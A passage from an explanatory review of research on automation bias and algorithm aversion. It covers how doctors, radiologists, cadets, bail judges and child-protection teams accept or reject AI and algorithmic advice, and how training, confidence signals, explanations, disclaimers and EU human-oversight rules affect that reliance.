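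If diffused responsibility causes errors, making one person answerable for the result should reduce them. The evidence is mixed. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), a review of 74 studies, lists emphasising users' accountability among the remedies. Romeo and Conti conclude that this remedy "lacks empirical support". They rely partly on *Check the box!* (Kupfer and colleagues, 2023), in which 93 people were asked to choose job candidates with the help of an AI dashboard. Stressing the participants' responsibility did not make them check the AI's recommendations more thoroughly. A sample of that size could have missed a small effect, and Kupfer and colleagues cite a flight simulation in which responsibility for accuracy or overall performance reduced automation bias.

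Mosier and colleagues found that making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance, but pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. One possible explanation is that conscientious people both feel responsible and check their instruments. If so, telling careless people that they are responsible won't make them careful. When an agency names an official as the decision-maker, it establishes whom to blame, which is useful for other reasons, but it may not make the official more likely to notice an error.

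### How much damage wrong advice does

Goddard and colleagues pooled results from studies of medical decision support and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 per cent. This is a relative increase, so if doctors would get 20 of 100 difficult cases wrong on their own, wrong advice would raise that to about 25. The estimate is an average over older systems and varied tasks, and individual experiments have found much larger drops in accuracy.

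The most striking drop in accuracy comes from a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to sort mammograms into the standard categories for likelihood of cancer. For each mammogram, the radiologists saw a category suggested by what they were told was an AI. Sánchez reports in *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) that the AI was simulated and that 12 of its 40 suggestions were wrong. Romeo and Conti give the radiologists' accuracy by level of experience.

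| Radiologists | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was right, so a hospital that looked only at those cases would see little difference between inexperienced and very experienced radiologists. When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were more than twice as accurate as the inexperienced ones but still misclassified more than half of the images.

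These figures don't show how much the wrong suggestions lowered the radiologists' accuracy, because their accuracy without any suggestion may have been below 80 per cent. Part of the drop may come from no longer having correct suggestions, and the rest from being influenced by wrong ones.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with the same limitation. The researchers recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors received the model's recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six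 cases.

Three assessors who didn't know which group a doctor was in scored the diagnoses and the reasoning behind them. Doctors with unchanged advice averaged 84.9 per cent and those with flawed advice averaged 73.3 per cent. The gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 8.3 to 19.7. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases with unchanged advice and 76.1 per cent with flawed advice.

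The effect on the three cases with flawed advice was probably larger than the overall gap, since half of the second group's recommendations were sound. But no group worked without AI, so the trial can't show whether doctors with flawed advice did worse than they would have alone. It does show that 20 hours of training and the freedom to ignore the advice did not fully protect them.

### Expertise and the kind of error

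Romeo and Conti found that experience in the task was the most consistent protection against accepting wrong advice. In a study of 210 nurses and doctors assessing wounds, those who were initially better at the diagnosis or had trained in wound care agreed less often with wrong AI advice. Bond and colleagues tested 30 doctors on electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity. When the automated diagnosis was wrong, accuracy fell from 85 to 42 per cent among doctors specialising in cardiology and from 86 to 27 per cent among the others. In Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, experts who had worked for more years also relied less on the AI.

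Experience helps less with problems that the system fails to flag. In the mammogram experiment, less experienced radiologists were more likely to accept a category that was too high, but all three groups made similar numbers of omission errors. Matzen and colleagues found in a series of visual searches that people had more trouble noticing a target the AI had missed than rejecting a false alarm. A false alarm directs attention to a particular spot that the person can inspect, but to find something the system missed, she has to search everywhere, as she would without the system.

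People's reliance on AI advice varies with how much they know about AI, as distinct from the task. Horowitz and Kahn gave 9,000 people AI advice on identifying aircraft. Those who knew very little about AI tended to avoid the advice, those with moderate knowledge relied on it too much, and those with the most knowledge came closest to relying on it appropriately. A short introductory course could therefore lead some staff who avoid AI advice to rely on it too much.

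Higher stakes don't seem to make people much more careful. Romeo and Conti conclude that risk does not significantly influence automation bias, although few of the studies they reviewed examined risk. Three of the 35 studies found no general automation bias. In those studies, people accepted advice that matched what they already thought.

### From experiments to hospitals and offices

Most of these experiments included far more errors than a working system would probably make. The supposed AI in the mammogram study was wrong 30 per cent of the time, and in Qazi and colleagues' trial, one group received wrong recommendations in half of the cases. Researchers do this because if an AI were wrong only once in 200 images, a radiologist would have to read thousands before anyone could estimate how often she accepted its mistakes.

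Rarer errors do less damage in total, even if people catch a smaller share of them. If a system is wrong in 300 of 1,000 cases and reviewers accept 60 per cent of its errors, 180 wrong decisions get through. Suppose a better system is wrong in only 20 cases, but its reviewers trust it more and accept 90 per cent of its errors. Then 18 wrong decisions get through, and there would be only 20 if reviewers accepted every error.

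However, the chance that a reviewer will notice when the system gets a person's case wrong has fallen from 40 per cent with the first system to 10 per cent with the better one. There are good reasons to expect such a fall. If a thorough check takes five minutes and always reveals any error present, a reviewer who checks every case finds an error about every 17 minutes with the first system and about every four hours with the second. With the second system, she gets little practice in recognising errors, and skipping the check is nearly always harmless. Romeo and Conti note that more accurate automation can strengthen trust and so increase automation bias. But the experiments with students, radiologists and doctors each used a single error rate, so none shows how quickly checking declines as errors become rarer.

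Participants also usually knew that they were in a study, which could distort the results in either direction. A radiologist may check more carefully than usual because researchers are watching, or less carefully because she knows no patient will suffer if she is wrong. Real hospitals also have safeguards, such as second readers and follow-up tests, that can catch an error after the first doctor has accepted it.

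Simulated errors may also differ from real ones. A researcher can plant an error in an easy case, where doctors would have been right without advice. A real model probably makes more of its mistakes on blurred images and unusual patients, which doctors also find difficult. Such errors are harder to catch, but the software causes fewer of the doctors' mistakes, since some doctors would have made them alone. Rosbach and colleagues avoided planted errors by using a working model, but it made substantial errors on about half of the images, partly because many came from collections it had not trained on.

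There is less evidence from ordinary care, but it confirms that the problem exists outside the laboratory. *Black Box Warning*, an article on AI in the treatment of infectious diseases, cites research on software that reads electrocardiograms. Clinicians accepted the software's wrong diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In 10 per cent of cases, patients received unnecessary drugs to control the heartbeat or prevent blood clots.

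Large trials have also found that AI can improve care despite automation bias. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to breast screening with AI support or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard method, and reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent. Cancers diagnosed between screenings, which include those the screening had missed, were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76). In a trial with 685 colonoscopy patients, doctors found precancerous growths in 55 per cent of patients when software highlighted suspicious growths, compared with 40 per cent without the software.

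The Swedish result is compatible with the experiment in which radiologists' accuracy fell sharply. The trial measured the net effect of a real system on ordinary screening, where most mammograms show no cancer, while the experiment measured how radiologists performed when the advice was wrong. A screening programme can detect more cancers overall even if its radiologists miss some they would have found alone.

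## When people reject good advice or follow it selectively

The radiologists in the Swedish screening trial could find more cancers with AI only if they acted on its correct warnings. If staff ignore a good system, patients and claimants lose the benefit it could have brought, and that loss may be larger than the harm from overtrust. Much of the evidence for overreliance comes from trials with planted errors. In ordinary work, an accurate system is right much more often than it is wrong, so its users have many more chances to reject good advice than to accept bad advice.

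Suppose that a system gives yes-or-no answers and that a share *e* of them are wrong. A reviewer accepts a share *a* of the wrong answers and rejects a share *r* of the right ones. Overreliance then causes errors in *e* × *a* of all cases, and underreliance in (1 − *e*) × *r*. The two are equal when

*r* = *a* × *e* ÷ (1 − *e*)

If 10 per cent of a system's answers are wrong and a reviewer accepts 60 per cent of those, she makes more mistakes through distrust than through trust when she rejects more than about one in 15 of the right answers (6.7 per cent).

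The calculation gives a different result for an inaccurate system. In the earlier pilot example, only 14 per cent of the people the fraud tool flagged had committed fraud. For every 100 people flagged, a reviewer who accepted 60 per cent of the false flags would pursue about 52 honest people and miss at most 14 frauds by rejecting correct flags. The argument that distrust is the bigger problem therefore works only for accurate systems. It also depends on counting all mistakes equally, although wrongly stopping a family's benefits may do far more harm than missing a small overpayment.

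### Aversion and appreciation

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey introduced the term in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In their experiments, people forecast outcomes such as how well business students would do, and chose whether to stake their earnings on an algorithm's forecasts or a person's. Those who had seen the algorithm's forecasts, including its mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform the person. They seemed to forgive a person's mistakes more readily than the algorithm's.

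Logg, Minson and Moore found the opposite tendency in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). People gave more weight to the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than another person. The tasks included guessing someone's weight from a photograph and predicting which songs would be popular. The preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professional forecasters relied on the algorithm less than other people did, which made them less accurate.

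These results are compatible. People tend to favour an algorithm when they have not seen it fail, when the alternative is a stranger's opinion and when they have no expertise of their own. They tend to turn against it after seeing errors, or when it competes with their own judgement. Irlenbusch (2026) also treats aversion and appreciation as responses to circumstances rather than opposing traits in *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments. He adds that people can refuse to use an algorithm on principle, for instance if they believe that machines should not make decisions about people at all.

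A caseworker might favour a new fraud score at first, then lose trust in it after it flags a few cases wrongly. This is a mistake only if the score is still better than the alternative. Researchers know little about how such attitudes develop over months of use. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, cite evidence that early mistakes by an algorithm can make people rely on it too little later. But only 51 of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance they reviewed took account of how behaviour changes with repeated use.

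### Cadets and civilians

Few experiments measure both kinds of error in the same task. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tried to do so in *What is Human in Judgment?*, with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Each cadet looked briefly at pictures of aircraft and decided from the wings and tail whether each one was friendly or hostile. The cadet then usually received an identification, randomly right or wrong, from a supposed AI or human analyst, and could keep or change the first answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from Horowitz and Kahn's earlier experiment, which had used the same task with 9,000 people in nine countries.

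In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time and the civilians 9.0 per cent. Those figures include rounds in which the advice was right. When the researchers looked only at wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, they estimated that cadets followed it 8 per cent of the time and civilians 18 per cent.

The cadets knew more about AI, and their training may have helped. They were also much better at the task, correctly identifying 77 per cent of the aircraft in practice rounds, compared with 52 per cent for the civilians. Guessing would have produced a score of about 50 per cent. The gap in overreliance remained after adjustment for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill.

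Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups showed algorithm aversion about 45 per cent of the time, and conclude that people reject right advice far more often than they accept wrong advice. The numbers don't support this. The researchers counted 229 of 516 rounds as aversion among the cadets, and those 516 are roughly all the cadets' easy rounds with AI advice. The advice would have been right in only about 258 of them, so the count implies that cadets disagreed with right advice nearly nine times out of ten. That is very unlikely for people who were good at the task. The count probably includes rounds in which cadets kept their first answer because it already matched the advice. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about aversion, though it is informative about overreliance.

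The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they were told the adviser had been extensively tested as when they were told its testing was unfinished. The description made no clear difference to the civilians. Considering testing is sensible in principle, but here the "tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other.

### Two AI systems and three doctors

Doctors might reject fewer right answers if they could see where the answers came from. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked three doctors to review AI answers to 315 medical cases with images. The doctors ranked three answers to each case by how willing they would be to adopt them. One answer came from OpenAI's o3 model with tools such as literature search and clinical calculators, one from o3 without tools, and one from GPT-4o, an older model.

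The researchers defined overreliance as ranking a wrong answer first, and aversion as ranking a right answer second or third.

| | o3 with tools | o3 without tools |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 110 of 315 | 70 of 315 |
| Overreliance (wrong answers ranked first) | 49 of 205 (24%) | 67 of 245 (27%) |
| Aversion (right answers not ranked first) | 5 of 110 (5%) | 37 of 70 (53%) |

The doctors seem to have rejected far fewer right answers from the version with tools, and to have accepted no more wrong ones. In one case, a woman with asthma had a dangerously fast heartbeat. The version without tools recommended adenosine, the usual treatment, but the version with tools found a guideline warning against it for people with asthma and recommended another drug. The doctor could see the guideline and check the reasoning against it.

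However, the ranking method exaggerates both aversion and overreliance. The doctors had to put exactly one answer first, so if both versions of o3 were right, at least one right answer counted as aversion. If all three answers were wrong, the one ranked first still counted as overreliance. The 53 per cent may largely reflect a preference for the better documented of two right answers. The answers also date from June 2025, so their low accuracy is a poor guide to current models.

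### The cost of unused advice

Rejecting correct advice can be disastrous. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They say the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

In medicine, the harm may be less visible. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues randomly assigned 50 US doctors to diagnose written cases with either their usual reference sources or those sources plus GPT-4. Each doctor had an hour for up to six cases. Assessors who didn't know each doctor's group scored the diagnoses, the reasoning behind them and the proposed next steps.

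Access to GPT-4 made little difference to doctors' diagnostic scores. The median was 76 per cent with it and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yet GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it (95 per cent confidence interval 2 to 30), and it also outscored the doctors who had access to it.

This doesn't prove that the doctors rejected GPT-4's advice. The researchers carefully designed the prompts when they tested the model alone, while the doctors wrote their own. More than a quarter of the 50 doctors had used the model at most once before. Some may have asked about one symptom instead of the whole case, and so never seen the right diagnosis. Such doctors would need to learn how to use the model, and telling them to trust it more would not help.

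Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a more recent study, in which the company's diagnostic system far outscored doctors on simulated cases. The further an AI is ahead of a doctor, the more accuracy she loses by overruling it without good reason. Suppose an AI is right in 80 per cent of cases and a doctor in 40 per cent, and she replaces its diagnosis with her own in one case in five, chosen at random. Accuracy would fall from 80 per cent to 72 per cent (0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 40). She would do better if she overruled it mainly when it was wrong, but she would need some way of recognising those cases. A doctor can also examine real patients, unlike simulated ones, and notice things that nobody has written down.

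### Judges who overrule risk scores

Bail judges decide whether a defendant goes free before trial. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) examined 37,855 decisions by 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city between 2016 and 2020. The law required these judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or an arrest for a new crime. A simple points system scored these risks and recommended release or detention.

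The judges followed the algorithm selectively. They overruled 12 per cent of its recommendations to release and 54 per cent of its recommendations to detain, or 18 per cent overall. The recommendations still influenced their decisions, as release rates dropped by 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detention.

A judge may overrule the algorithm simply because she is more lenient. To separate leniency from skill, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 per cent of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the 80 per cent with the lowest risk scores had been released instead. The judge had jailed some of those people, so nobody knew what they would have done outside. The researchers estimated this from the records of more lenient judges, which was possible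 because the court's rota assigned cases more or less at random.

Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 per cent beat it. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent. Nearly 70 per cent of the judges did worse than if they had picked the same number of defendants at random, though that estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 14 percentage points.

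Discretion also widened racial disparities more often than it narrowed them. The researchers compared release rates for white and non-white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. Only about a third of the judges had a smaller gap than the algorithm would have produced. Judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to be fairer, so most of the others were not giving up accuracy for equality.

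In a survey, the less skilled judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race, while the more skilled ones put more weight on mental health, drug use and financial resources, which the algorithm did not consider. The less skilled judges also overreacted to vivid events. After hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they became much more likely to jail other defendants with low scores.

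Arrests are an imperfect measure of crime because they also depend on whom the police watch, but the results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates. A judge might also release a riskier defendant for humane reasons, such as a sick child at home. The law did not allow this here, but someone who thinks it should would judge these overrides less harshly.

Judges may also follow advice for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote, then returned to normal. Misconduct rates hardly changed. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright found that a recommendation of leniency made lenient bail decisions 30 to 40 per cent more common in borderline cases. She suggests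 that recommendations change the consequences a judge faces for a decision. Judges may expect more blame for a release that goes wrong if the algorithm advised against it.

### Child protection teams

Child protection workers in Colorado also departed from an algorithm's ranking, but with better results. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a randomised trial in one county with 4,681 children reported as possible victims of abuse or neglect. Teams of about five workers decided which families to investigate, and chose about 30 per cent. For a random half of the households, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 for each child. The score, based mainly on the family's past contact with child protection, predicted the child's chance of being placed in foster care within two years. Teams did not have to use it, but they recorded it in at least 73 per cent of cases where it was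 available.

The researchers then followed the children's hospital records. When teams had access to the score, injury admissions fell by 21 per cent, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children (*p* = .068), and an index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (*p* = .046). The researchers chose the six outcomes in advance, but not the index combining them, so the evidence of benefit is promising but not conclusive.

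Teams with access to the score did not investigate more children overall, or more children with high scores. They seem to have chosen better among children with similar scores. The children they decided not to investigate had fewer harm-related hospital visits afterwards, and investigators found injuries more often among the children they visited. The score left out the caller's current allegation, which the team had just heard, so a worker who merely obeyed the score would have ignored the most urgent information. Notes of the discussions suggest that the score drew the teams' attention to siblings, custody and recent changes in the family.

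Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if the county had simply investigated the 30 per cent of children with the highest scores. Even under assumptions that favoured it, the algorithm did no better than teams with access to the score. It would also have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children than teams without the score did, so human discretion narrowed disparities in this respect.

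The effect on Black children is less certain. Without the score, teams were about 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-median risk than other children with similar scores. With the score, the gap almost disappeared. But the sample included only 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23. Differences in hospital-recorded harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income also appeared to shrink by half or more, but these changes were not statistically significant.

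A second trial, reported in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026), covered 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County and had a different pattern. Supervisors who saw a risk score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and offered them more services, while decisions about lower-risk children changed little. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence of wider racial disparities. The fall may be partly because relatives and neighbours are less likely to report a family whose child is in foster care.

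The bail judges and the Colorado teams differed in their working conditions as well as their skill. The judges usually decided before the hearing, from a written report and without speaking to the defendant. The report included information that the algorithm had not used, such as details of the charges, signs of mental illness and sometimes a court officer's advice to overrule the algorithm. The teams had just heard the current allegation, discussed each family together and had to agree on a decision. These conditions were not randomly assigned, so the two studies can't show which mattered most.

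### Advice that fits a stereotype

Selective adherence means following advice when it matches a stereotype about a group and disregarding it when it doesn't. For example, a caseworker might accept a high fraud score for a migrant without question but look for an innocent explanation when a native-born claimant has the same score.

Following advice selectively can produce discrimination even if the software treats both groups alike. Suppose a system flags 100 migrants and 100 other claimants, and 50 flags in each group are false. If a caseworker accepts 80 per cent of the false flags for migrants and 40 per cent of those for other people, she wrongly pursues 40 migrants and 20 others. Anyone who tested only the software would find equal error rates. Her average overreliance rate, 60 per cent, would not show the difference either.

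Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested for selective adherence in three Dutch experiments, published in 2023 as *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. In an experiment with 904 people, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched group stereotypes, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. The researchers repeated the experiment with 1,345 civil servants and did not find the same pattern. They suggest that the civil servants had become more alert to discrimination after a recent scandal over false fraud accusations against Dutch families, in which an algorithm had played a part. None of the three experiments showed that people deferred more to an algorithm than to a human expert.

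The experiments therefore provide stronger evidence of selective adherence among the public than among officials, but officials may still overrule advice selectively. Grimon and Mills cite Albright's earlier finding that people overrode algorithms in ways that reinforced existing biases. The judges who gave more weight to race also fit this pattern, although the bail study did not test whether they treated the same recommendation differently for different groups.

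### Telling right outputs from wrong ones

Overreliance and underreliance both occur because people often can't tell which outputs are wrong. They can then only decide how many outputs to accept, and if they accept more, they follow more bad advice but reject less good advice. The doctors in Srinivasan and Thomason's experiment and the online workers in Beck and colleagues' both showed this trade-off. Changing how much people trust a system in general will not give them a way to recognise its mistakes.

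The Colorado teams and the best judges seem to have had such a way, because they used relevant facts that the algorithm had not considered. The less skilled judges also had extra facts but gave weight to the wrong ones. To learn which facts matter, people need to find out how their decisions turned out, but they often learn about only one kind of mistake. A judge who releases a dangerous defendant may read about the next crime in a newspaper, but no one can find out whether a defendant she jailed would have stayed out of trouble.

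## What training, warnings and human review achieve

An organisation that can't improve a system can still try to change how its staff use it. It can train them, show them how likely each of the system's answers is to be right, make them decide before they see its advice, or add explanations and disclaimers. European law also relies on human review as a safeguard. A fair test of these remedies must count both the wrong answers staff accept and the right ones they reject.

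### Training

Training can teach staff what kinds of mistakes a system makes and how to check its answers. But the doctors in Qazi and colleagues' 2025 trial had 20 hours of training and still followed wrong advice. All of them were trained, so the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

Training may still help people get more from good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) cites recent work suggesting that AI helps doctors more when they also learn how to use it. Someone who learns to describe a case fully will get better answers but won't necessarily notice the bad ones.

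Training courses also take place long before the decisions they are meant to influence. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) cites medical research in which interventions at the moment of diagnosis improved accuracy more than teaching doctors about bias in advance. Most of the other remedies take effect while the person is making the decision.

### Confidence signals

A confidence signal shows how likely a particular answer is to be right. If the signal is accurate, staff can spend their time on doubtful answers and accept the rest. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which a confidence score helped people match their trust in a model to its reliability.

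*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested such a signal on 72 doctors with AI training. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a coloured light beside each recommendation.

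According to Lahore University of Management Sciences, which registered the trial, the light's colour depended on the average confidence rating that three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) assigned to the recommendation. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100 per cent, and green at 100 per cent.

Qazi and colleagues report that doctors who saw the accuracy figure and the light scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, scores on those cases were about 15 points higher. The doctors received both cues together, so the trial can't show which one helped. It also had no group working without AI, so the doctors with the cues may still have done worse on the flawed cases than they would have alone.

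The light may have performed better in the study than it would in ordinary use, because the researchers inserted the errors themselves. A model can probably detect a mistake that someone else has put into a sound answer more easily than one it would make itself. In ordinary use, the mistakes would be ChatGPT's own, and one of the three raters, GPT-5.1, would be judging its own answer.

### When the checkers share an error

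Suppose three models check an answer and each misses 30 per cent of errors. If they miss errors independently, all three will miss only 2.7 per cent (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If they always miss the same errors, all three will miss 30 per cent, and the second and third models will catch no additional errors.

Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but the majority often chose a different one. Better models may not solve this, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of more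 accurate models were more likely to give the same answer when both were wrong.

A traffic light averages ratings instead of counting votes, but shared errors weaken an average too. If *n* raters are equally accurate and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, then

Error variance of the average = error variance of one rater × [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*] ÷ *n*

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. At that correlation, averaging three raters removes only about 15 per cent of the error variance, compared with about 53 per cent at a correlation of 0.2, which is typical of human forecasters, and 67 per cent if the errors are unrelated. The correlation may be different when models rate diagnoses.

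A shared error can also make the light harmful, because a green light on a wrong diagnosis gives the doctor a reason to stop checking, and she may miss a mistake she would have caught without it. Requiring 100 per cent confidence for green reduces this risk but leaves more right answers orange. Before using such a light, a hospital could test it on old cases with known diagnoses and count how many of the model's errors got a green light. It could also use a different kind of check, such as a laboratory test or a review by a colleague who hasn't seen the AI's answer.

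### Deciding before seeing the advice

A cognitive forcing function interrupts a quick judgement to make a person think. Doctors use some, such as checklists and a pause before settling on a diagnosis. Buçinca and colleagues tested the idea with AI advice on 199 online workers, who looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. The advice came from a simulated AI that misidentified that ingredient in a quarter of the pictures.

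Some workers saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation straight away. With the forcing designs, workers saw the suggestion only after making their own choice, waiting 30 seconds, or clicking a button, depending on the design. Other workers had no AI. The table shows how well each group identified the ingredient to replace.

| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all pictures | 42% | 56% | 57% |
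| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, although people with no AI still did much better on the same pictures. Overall accuracy rose by only 1 point. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the pictures, so the 19-point gain on those should have raised overall accuracy by nearly 5 points. Accuracy on the other pictures must have fallen, from about 72 to 67 per cent by this arithmetic. The workers seem to have relied less on the AI without getting much better at telling when it was right.

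The three forcing designs had similar effects, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than a 30-second wait. People also tended to dislike the designs that reduced overreliance most, which matters in an office where staff can find ways around a tedious step. Forcing didn't help everyone equally. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy demanding thinking improved from 2 to 11 per cent correct on the complete task, which included choosing the best replacement. Other people improved from 3 to 6 per cent, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

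Tests with clinicians have not shown a clear advantage to forming an opinion before seeing the AI's. In *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 9.9 points higher than with their usual resources, and those who gave their own opinion first scored 6.8 points higher. The difference was not statistically significant (*p* = .22). Because these are overall scores, deciding first could still have helped when the AI was wrong and hurt when it was right.

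In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors answered medical questions alone and with a language model's help. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent with help. When a doctor's own answer was wrong and the model's was right, the doctor adopted the right answer 64 per cent of the time. When the doctor was right and the model was wrong, the doctor gave up the right answer about 35 per cent of the time. The doctors could evidently tell good advice from bad to some extent, but reaching the right answer themselves only partly protected them from bad advice.

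### Explanations

An explanation should let a user find the flaw in a wrong answer, but the user has to read it and compare it with the facts, which takes effort. Buçinca and colleagues argue that people often skip this and treat the presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent, which can make a wrong answer more persuasive.

*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites research showing that explanations prevent blind acceptance only if they make checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. A caseworker can quickly check "the March payslip shows £900, but the claimant reported £600" against the payslip. She can do little to check "unusual income pattern: +0.31", although it may describe the model's calculation more faithfully. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, also reports that people defer to AI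 more when its answers are harder to verify.

The format of an explanation also matters. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 real cases. One group worked without AI. The others received GPT-4's output as a diagnosis alone, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's mistakes.

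| Format | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation was right or wrong. Radiologists followed fewer wrong diagnoses with step-by-step reasoning than with the list, but about as many as with no explanation. The table therefore only partly supports Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists recognise errors.

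Some of the gain probably came from better advice, since GPT-4 was correct more often when it produced step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists also accepted correct diagnoses slightly more often in this format. The format's advantage remained when the researchers adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4 was correct (*p* = .016). It disappeared when they kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was either correct in every format or wrong in all of them, although that left fewer cases.

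The result for the list is more worrying, because doctors often work through a list of possible diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so a radiologist may not consider a sixth. However, GPT-4 got more cases wrong with the list, and the radiologists might have made the same mistake alone in some of them.

### Disclaimers

A disclaimer such as "AI can make mistakes" is easy to add, but it usually appears under right and wrong answers alike, so it can't help anyone tell them apart. At most, it might lower trust in all of them.

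In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) asked 52 people to rate short paragraphs of advice on finance, medicine and AI. Some paragraphs had no disclaimer, while others had one in small text, in bold or in a banner at the top. Trust was generally high, averaging 3.9 on a five-point scale. The disclaimer's position did not significantly affect how much people said it influenced them. One participant said the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits, which increased their confidence.

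This is weak evidence. Todkar, a high-school student, presented the study as exploratory, and it measured opinions instead of decisions. People who saw no disclaimer still rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.1 out of 5, so many of them can't have understood the question as he intended. The study suggests that a disclaimer can backfire with some people, but it doesn't show how often.

### Human oversight as a legal safeguard

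European law gives human reviewers a central role. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions made by software alone. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, lending and public benefits. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them, notice when something is wrong, and disregard or reverse the output. Under the article, overseers should also be able to remain aware of automation bias. The trials of trained doctors suggest that awareness alone is a weak remedy.

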